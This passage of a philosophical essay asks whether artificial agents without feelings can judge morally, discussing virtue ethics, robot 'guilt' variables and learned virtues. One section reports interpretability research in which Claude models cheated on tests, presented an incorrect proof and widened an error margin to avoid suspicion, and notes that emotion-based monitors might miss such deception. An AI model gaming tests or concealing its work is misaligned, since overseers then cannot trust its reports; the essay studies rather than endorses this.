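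Virtue theorists would disagree about whether any substitute could be good enough. An unfelt state might provide the sensitivity that McDowell requires. Nussbaum and Zagzebski count feeling as part of moral perception, so on their views an agent with a substitute would always perceive less than a person can. It might still reach the right verdicts, depending on what emotions do for a judge and whether something else can do the same.

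### Five jobs

Suppose the friend in the hospital room did wince at the joke. The wince would draw her attention to the sheet and mark the patient's humiliation as more important than the funny story she had been about to tell. If the visitor then whispered that laughter is good for patients, and that the man would complain if he minded, she might not be able to say what was wrong with this argument, but the feeling would stop her from accepting it straight away. If she had made the joke herself, guilt would help her remember the mistake and watch for the same signs next time. How bad she felt for the patient would also be some evidence of how bad it is to be in his position.

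| Job | Possible substitute | When the substitute fails |
|---|---|---|
| Directing attention | A detector that interrupts other work | The harm shows itself in a way that the detector doesn't pick up |
| Marking importance | A number stored with a fact or a memory | The number suits an earlier situation but not this one |
| Resisting a tempting argument | A limit that no argument can change | The limit is mistaken |
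| Learning from mistakes | A penalty after a bad result | The agent never finds out about the harm |
| Supplying evidence of value | Other people's reports of what matters to them | Nobody has reported this kind of harm |

Emotion's role in supplying evidence of value is probably the hardest to replace. Somebody has to decide what a detector looks for and which results bring a penalty, which requires already knowing what is good and bad for people. An agent without feelings has to learn this from its designers, the people around it or what people have written, because it can't learn it from its own reactions.

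Borotschnig (2025), in *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a design that lets an agent quickly mark what is important. He thinks emotions evolved as rough ways to assess a situation when there is no time to work out the consequences of every action. His agent stores each event in memory with a tag recording the emotion the event called for. When a new situation resembles a stored one, the agent applies the old tag and combines it with signals about its current needs, which makes it more likely to choose some actions than others. Borotschnig argues that a system this simple would feel nothing, and calls such an agent an affective zombie.

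A hospital robot built like this might store the visitor's joke with a tag for shame and avoid joking about the next patient's body. But the next patient may be making such jokes himself and hoping somebody will join in. The tag helps only if the robot can tell which situations are alike in the way that matters, which is what McDowell and his critics disagree about. People make the same sort of mistake. Borotschnig mentions transference, in which someone unknowingly carries feelings about one person over to another.

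### An alarm for distress

Even a simple detector can make an artificial agent respond to distress. In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives an artificial assistant a camera, a microphone and a list of scored cues. Weeping counts 5, a cry of pain 4, the word "stop" 4, a grimace 2 and a laugh −3. If the total reaches 5, the assistant stops its current task and attends to the patient.

| Scene | Total | Alarm | Is someone doing wrong? |
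|---|---|---|---|
| A careless porter knocks a patient's wound, and she cries out and grimaces | 4 + 2 = 6 | Yes | Yes |
| A man bullies his sick wife until she weeps and tells him to stop | 5 + 4 = 9 | Yes | Yes |
| A patient weeps over a loving letter from her son | 5 | Yes | No |
| The visitor jokes about the smell, and the patient laughs late and pulls up the sheet | −3 | No | Yes |

The alarm catches the harms its designer had in mind but misses the quiet humiliation. The designer could add the sheet to the list, but it would have to count for at least 8 to outweigh the laugh, and then every patient who felt cold would set off the alarm.

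A learned signal could do better. Suppose the designer trains the alarm on recordings of a thousand visits, along with what each patient later told a trusted nurse about the visit. The alarm might learn to add nothing when a patient only pulls up a sheet, but to add 9 when the patient also laughs late after a remark about their own body, without anyone having to think of that combination or describe it. The joke about the smell would then score 6, and a patient who was just cold would score 0.

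The learned alarm would still miss patients who hide their humiliation by joking back. If they also tell the nurse that the visit was fun, their recordings will be labelled wrongly, and collecting more recordings like these wouldn't help. Humiliation is also uncommon, so many alarms could be false. Suppose it happens in 20 of the next 1,000 visits, and the alarm catches 16 of these but also goes off in 49 (5 per cent) of the other 980. Only about one alarm in four would be right.

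How much this matters depends on what the assistant does next. If it tells the visitor that he has been cruel, it will be wrong three times out of four. If it only looks again, as Brady thinks a person should when they feel an emotion, the false alarms do little harm. But the assistant then needs more than distress to tell the real cases from the false ones. A good physiotherapist may make a man cry while teaching him to walk again, and a visitor who reads a sleeping patient's letters wrongs him without causing any distress.

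### A robot's guilt

In *An Ethical Adaptor* (2009), the roboticists Ronald Arkin and Patrick Ulam described a substitute for guilt in military robots. It works roughly as follows:

1. Before the robot fires, it estimates how much harm the attack will do to civilians and their property.
2. Afterwards, it compares this estimate with the damage it observes.
3. If the damage is worse than expected, it raises a number that stands for guilt.
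4. When the number passes a threshold, the robot loses the use of its most destructive weapons. Higher thresholds remove further weapons, and above a maximum it can't fire at all.
5. The number can't fall during a mission, and only people can reset it afterwards.

Suppose the robot loses its bombs at 30, its missiles at 60 and everything else at 100. It attacks a lorry, expecting to hurt no civilians, but injures two. That adds 40, so it has no bombs for the rest of the mission. If a second attack adds 60, the total reaches 100 and the robot can't fire again, even at someone about to kill a crowd.

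The guilt variable protects against tempting arguments because no argument can lower it. A commander could not lower it by explaining that this target was different, which is a drawback if the commander is right.

A robot that represents guilt as a number is much worse at learning from mistakes than a soldier who feels it. A soldier who feels guilty about shooting at a wedding party will probably ask himself how he mistook it for a group of fighters. A higher number limits the robot to smaller weapons but doesn't change how it recognises wedding parties, so it could make the same mistake again. The number also rises only when the harm exceeds what the robot predicted, so ten correctly predicted civilian deaths would add nothing to it. People have to write other rules to determine whether those deaths were acceptable.

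### Agents that learn virtues

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke wanted artificial agents to acquire dispositions rather than only have options removed. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) represents each virtue as a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections. When the agent meets a situation, the network for the relevant virtue determines what it does. The agent then checks whether the result raised or lowered its *eudaimonia*, Aristotle's word for flourishing, which here means a score the designer defines. A learning system strengthens the dispositions that raised the score and weakens those that lowered it.

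Stenseke tested artificial agents in BridgeWorld, a simulated world where agents have to balance cooperation against self-interest to prosper. He reports that they learned to deal with problems of cooperation, showed moral character, learned from experience and pursued eudaimonia, or flourishing. He means these terms functionally, so he isn't claiming that the agents felt generous or enjoyed flourishing.

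An agent that learns from rewards might, for example, lose 1 point when it gives food away and gain 5 when it keeps another agent from starving. Giving to a starving agent then brings a net gain of 4 points, while giving to a well-fed one loses 1, so the agent learns to feed only the hungry. It learns this because the designer decided that hunger matters. Without the 5-point reward, giving would always lose a point, and the same procedure would teach the agent to keep all its food.

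An Aristotelian could point out that children also depend on their upbringing, and that racist parents train racist children. But children sometimes reject what their parents taught them. Huckleberry Finn's affection for Jim helped keep him from handing Jim over, even though the morality he grew up with had no place for that affection. If an agent learns only from a reward that gives no weight to people like Jim, it will have nothing comparable to keep it from acting against them.

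Agents could also learn by copying good people. Stenseke describes a 2019 proposal by Govindarajulu and colleagues in which an agent adopts another as a role model if the other's actions repeatedly trigger a functional version of admiration in it. The agent then generalises from what its role model does. But an action triggers this admiration partly because it had a result the agent desired, so an agent with bad desires would pick bad role models. Stenseke also reports the philosopher William Bauer's objection that agents that learn by imitation will only be as virtuous as the people they imitate.

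Vishwanath, Bøhn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Artificial Virtuous Agents*, drop Aristotle's requirement of emotion. They define artificial virtues by their use. An artificially brave rescue robot, for example, would strike the right balance between taking risks and playing safe. They suggest training such agents in video games such as *Papers, Please*, where the player is an immigration officer who has to feed a family and can take bribes. Letting a spy in has no immediate consequences but later affects the country's fate.

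A game like this would be a hard test of learning from mistakes, since the penalty arrives long after the decision that caused it. A human player's guilt is usually about something in particular, such as the man with the forged passport, but a low score at the end doesn't show which decision was the mistake. An agent can work this out by playing thousands of times, but outside a game it can't repeatedly let in spies to learn the consequences.

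### Emotion concepts in Claude

The designers of these agents put in the substitutes on purpose, but language models may have acquired some from their training. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, looked for such substitutes in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, describes their study and disputes how to interpret it.

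When a model processes text, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with very many dimensions. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. They used the model's activity on these stories to find a direction in the space, or vector, for each emotion. The vectors were arranged much as psychologists arrange human emotions, by how pleasant they are and how aroused the person is. The vectors came from the model's original training on human writing rather than from later safety training.

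Claude's emotion vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the text at that point, rather than a lasting mood. The same vector responded whether the emotion related to a character in a story, the user or the model's own situation. Sofroniew and colleagues call these states functional emotions because they affect what the model writes and does, but the term does not imply that Claude feels anything.

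Finding such vectors is not enough to show that a model has functional emotions, because a much simpler method that involves no such emotions can give similar results. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used ready-made lists of numbers that represent individual words and don't change with context. Averaging these over a passage identified its emotion fairly well, even when the writer had been told not to name the emotion or use a synonym. On a standard collection of passages labelled with 27 emotions, the method ranked a passage that expressed a given emotion above one that didn't about 80 per cent of the time.

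Steering, which means changing the model's activity, gives better evidence because word lists can't explain the results. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude along the vector for desperation, it became more likely to cheat by finding a way to pass a test without doing the task, though its writing showed no sign of desperation. Steering it away from calm also increased cheating, but its writing then looked agitated, with words in capitals and open statements that it was going to cheat.

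Anthropic used the same method on a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported the results in April 2026. The desperation vector rose while the model was failing at a task and fell when it found a way to finish, even by cheating. When the model was asked to prove something unprovable, the vector rose, fell when the model settled on a trivial trick, and rose briefly when the trick seemed likely to fail. The vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as the model presented an incorrect proof.

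In other experiments, pushing the model towards pleasant emotions made it take more destructive actions, while pushing it towards unpleasant ones made it deliberate more and take fewer. Misgivings have a similar effect on a person about to do something rash. But desperation is also unpleasant, and it was associated with more cheating, so a designer couldn't make a model behave better just by making its states more negative or more positive. This fits Aristotle's view that the right amount of a feeling depends on the occasion.

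Peiris doubts that the vectors represent emotions. She proposes that the model instead represents the kind of situation it is in, such as having few options left or having broken a rule while someone is watching, and continues as such situations usually do. Because people describe these situations in emotional language, an emotion vector picks up part of the pattern. This would explain why the vectors for paranoia and perfectionism had the same effect on destructive actions, although perfectionism is a character trait, not an emotion. It would also explain the satisfaction over the false proof, since the model was in the situation of someone handing in finished work.

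As a test, she proposes checking the emotion vectors in an episode where Mythos Preview deliberately widened a margin of error so that its answer would look less suspicious. Anthropic analysed the episode with another method and found activity associated with concealment, but did not report what the emotion vectors were doing. If they stayed flat, something else drove the deception, and anyone monitoring the model's "emotions" to catch bad behaviour would have missed it.

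Peiris's doubt matters a great deal for monitoring, but less for whether a model has substitutes for emotion. A state that registers a lack of options and makes extreme measures more likely has many of the same effects as desperation, including harmful ones, whatever we call it. These results don't show that such states make a model better at telling right from wrong, because the experiments measured the model's actions, not its moral judgments.

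Researchers could test this directly by removing the component along the compassion vector from the model's activity and comparing its answers before and after. They would use cases with agreed answers, including some where compassion helps people see an unstated harm and others where it misleads them, as it did with Sheri Summers and the waiting list. If the model began to miss unstated harms but still answered factual questions correctly, the compassion state had been helping it to judge. If it also became fairer about waiting lists, the state had been misleading it too.

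### Appearance and conduct

Some philosophers think artificial agents should be judged by their outward signs of emotion rather than by whether they feel it. Mark Coeckelbergh argued in *Moral Appearances* (2010) that a robot which only followed rules would resemble a psychopath, because human morality depends on emotion. But people can't inspect one another's feelings, so they go by how others look and behave. He suggested that if a robot appeared convincingly enough to have the right emotions, it could take part in moral life much as people do.

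This argument is mainly about trust and how people would treat such a robot. It bears somewhat on reliability, since a robot that winced at exactly the right moments would have to be good at detecting humiliation. But a robot can also seem caring by telling every patient how sorry it is, a behavioural proxy that requires no detection. The experiments on Claude add another reason for caution, because pushing the model towards desperation changed what it did without changing how it sounded.

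Gounaris, Kosteletos and Kolliniati (2025), in *Virtue in the Machine*, propose assessing an artificial system by its conduct and achievements over time. They start from Aristotle's remark that the virtue of an eye is to see well. An artificial tutor could count as virtuous in this sense if it did its job excellently, whether or not it was literally a moral agent. They are more cautious about systems used in asylum, border control and justice. They think Aristotelian standards can help people evaluate such a system but are poorly suited to designing one, because someone must fix the system's ultimate goal in advance and the system can't deliberate about that goal itself.

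A system's record of conduct is direct evidence of its reliability, but the record has to be long. Suppose a system decides 300 asylum cases without a serious mistake. Even if these cases were a random sample, its true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, if it decided 20,000 cases a year, it would make serious mistakes about 200 people. This estimate holds only if future applicants resemble past ones and somebody would have noticed a mistake in the first 300 cases.

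*Virtue and Artificial Moral Intelligence* (2020) proposes adding abilities such as perception, imagination and foresight to the assessment, because people develop these as they acquire virtue. An agent's good conduct so far may not show whether it has them. For example, an artificial tutor that has never taught a grieving pupil could have a perfect record without being able to respond well to one. An assessor can test the tutor's foresight by asking about a hypothetical grieving pupil, without knowing whether the tutor feels anything.

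In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) argues that something could be a genuine moral agent without having any experiences. She takes moral agency to require the ability to act, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons and moral understanding, and argues that none of these needs consciousness. To act intentionally, for example, an agent needs beliefs, desires and intentions. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and take a passport when going there, without the belief feeling like anything. Someone can also want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it.

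For Semler, having a concept means being able to use it accurately and in suitably sophisticated ways. Someone who has the concept of wrongness should at least be able to tell moral rules from conventional ones. Semler doesn't claim that any existing system has moral concepts. If she is right, an agent without feelings could be both reliable and responsible for what it does, and it might still be reliable even if she is wrong about responsibility.

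### What an unfeeling agent might lack

Mihaela Constantinescu and Roger Crisp argue that an artificial system can do what a virtuous person would do but can't be virtuous. They compare three ways a child might escape an oncoming car: a person pushes her clear, a robot does, or a stone rolls down a hill and knocks her aside. They place the robot somewhere between the person and the stone. It may do the right thing, but it doesn't act for the right reasons and from a settled character, as Aristotle required.

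Most of this concerns virtue, not reliability. The robot's reasons don't affect the child's safety, provided it would also save the next child. Constantinescu and Crisp do make one claim that bears on reliability, that artificial systems can't have the practical wisdom to see what particular circumstances call for. They contrast ethical deliberation, which takes account of particular people and their reasons, with the mathematical calculation inside a neural network. The contrast is doubtful, because we can't tell which facts about people a system can take into account just from knowing that it works by calculation, any more than we can tell what the friend can notice about the patient from knowing that her brain works by chemistry.

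Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, argues that feelings sometimes matter even if moral agents can judge reliably without them. She imagines artificial agents that do so and asks whether we should care who makes a moral decision. We shouldn't care which of two equally competent human doctors decides. But human agents feel emotions and can themselves be wronged, whereas the artificial ones have at most functional or behavioural equivalents of emotion. Semler argues that these differences can make it right to prefer a human decision-maker where relationships or some forms of responsibility are at stake. A mother whose son will not get the last hospital bed may want the decision to come from someone who can feel sorry about it. Semler says explicitly that the reason is not that humans judge better, so her argument does not challenge the reliability of unfeeling agents.

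In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that an algorithm that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons, so it makes no sense to hold it accountable. She holds that an agent must know from experience what pain is to understand what it means to hurt someone. Without feeling, an algorithm can only have values as items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights, and can't really value anything. Her argument is about responsibility, but the premise about pain could also affect whether such an agent can judge moral matters reliably.

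The distress alarm fits Véliz's description exactly, and it did fail because of its list. But her own comparison with zombies counts against a general conclusion about reliability. A zombie, in philosophy, is an imaginary creature that works exactly as a person does but has no experiences. In the hospital room, the friend's zombie twin would have looked at the sheet and changed the subject at the same moment as she did, because it has a state that does everything her wince does but isn't felt. So if zombies are possible, a lack of experience can't by itself make a judge less accurate. An actual algorithm may judge badly because it lacks some of the zombie's unfelt states, and engineers might be able to supply those.

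Véliz could reply that nothing could work exactly like a person without feeling pain, so the imagined zombie proves nothing. Even then, her premise would affect reliability only where having felt pain changes the moral judgment. It might do so for the silent injuries that people who had never felt pain underestimated.

*The heart of an AI* also argues that artificial systems can't make appropriate moral judgements because they lack emotions such as sympathy. It compares them to a researcher who has studied pigeons for years. He can predict where the birds will fly, but he couldn't choose a route by the earth's magnetic field, as they do, because he can't sense it. Similarly, an artificial system might learn which actions people usually approve of and still miss the nuances of a particular case.

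But the researcher could find magnetic north with a compass, which has no feelings. The analogy supports its conclusion only if nothing comparable could detect moral facts. That may be so if shapelessness is true, but it doesn't follow from the lack of a sense alone.

Leonardo Christov-Moore and his colleagues, who include Antonio Damasio, argue in *Preventing Antisocial Robots* (2023) that artificial systems need to be vulnerable. They say existing work on artificial empathy concentrates on recognising what people feel and responding in a suitable tone, both of which a psychopathic person can do. They recommend building agents that have to keep themselves in good condition and can be harmed, so that they can learn what harm is from their own case and respond to other people's harm in a similar way.

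Their main worry is that an agent without such empathy will *behave* badly, which is partly a matter of motivation. But the proposal is also relevant to how reliably the agent judges, because its own needs would give it evidence about value that didn't come from a list or from other people's reports. The proposal doesn't clearly require felt emotion. A robot could register falling battery power as a threat and treat a hungry man's situation as similar without feeling anything about either.

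How much the robot would learn depends on how far its needs resemble ours. Protecting a battery might teach it why taking a hungry man's food is bad. But it has nothing like dignity to lose, so being vulnerable wouldn't help it see what was wrong with the joke about the smell. A vulnerable robot would also have interests that could conflict with people's, and the people with early brain damage mostly went wrong in such conflicts.
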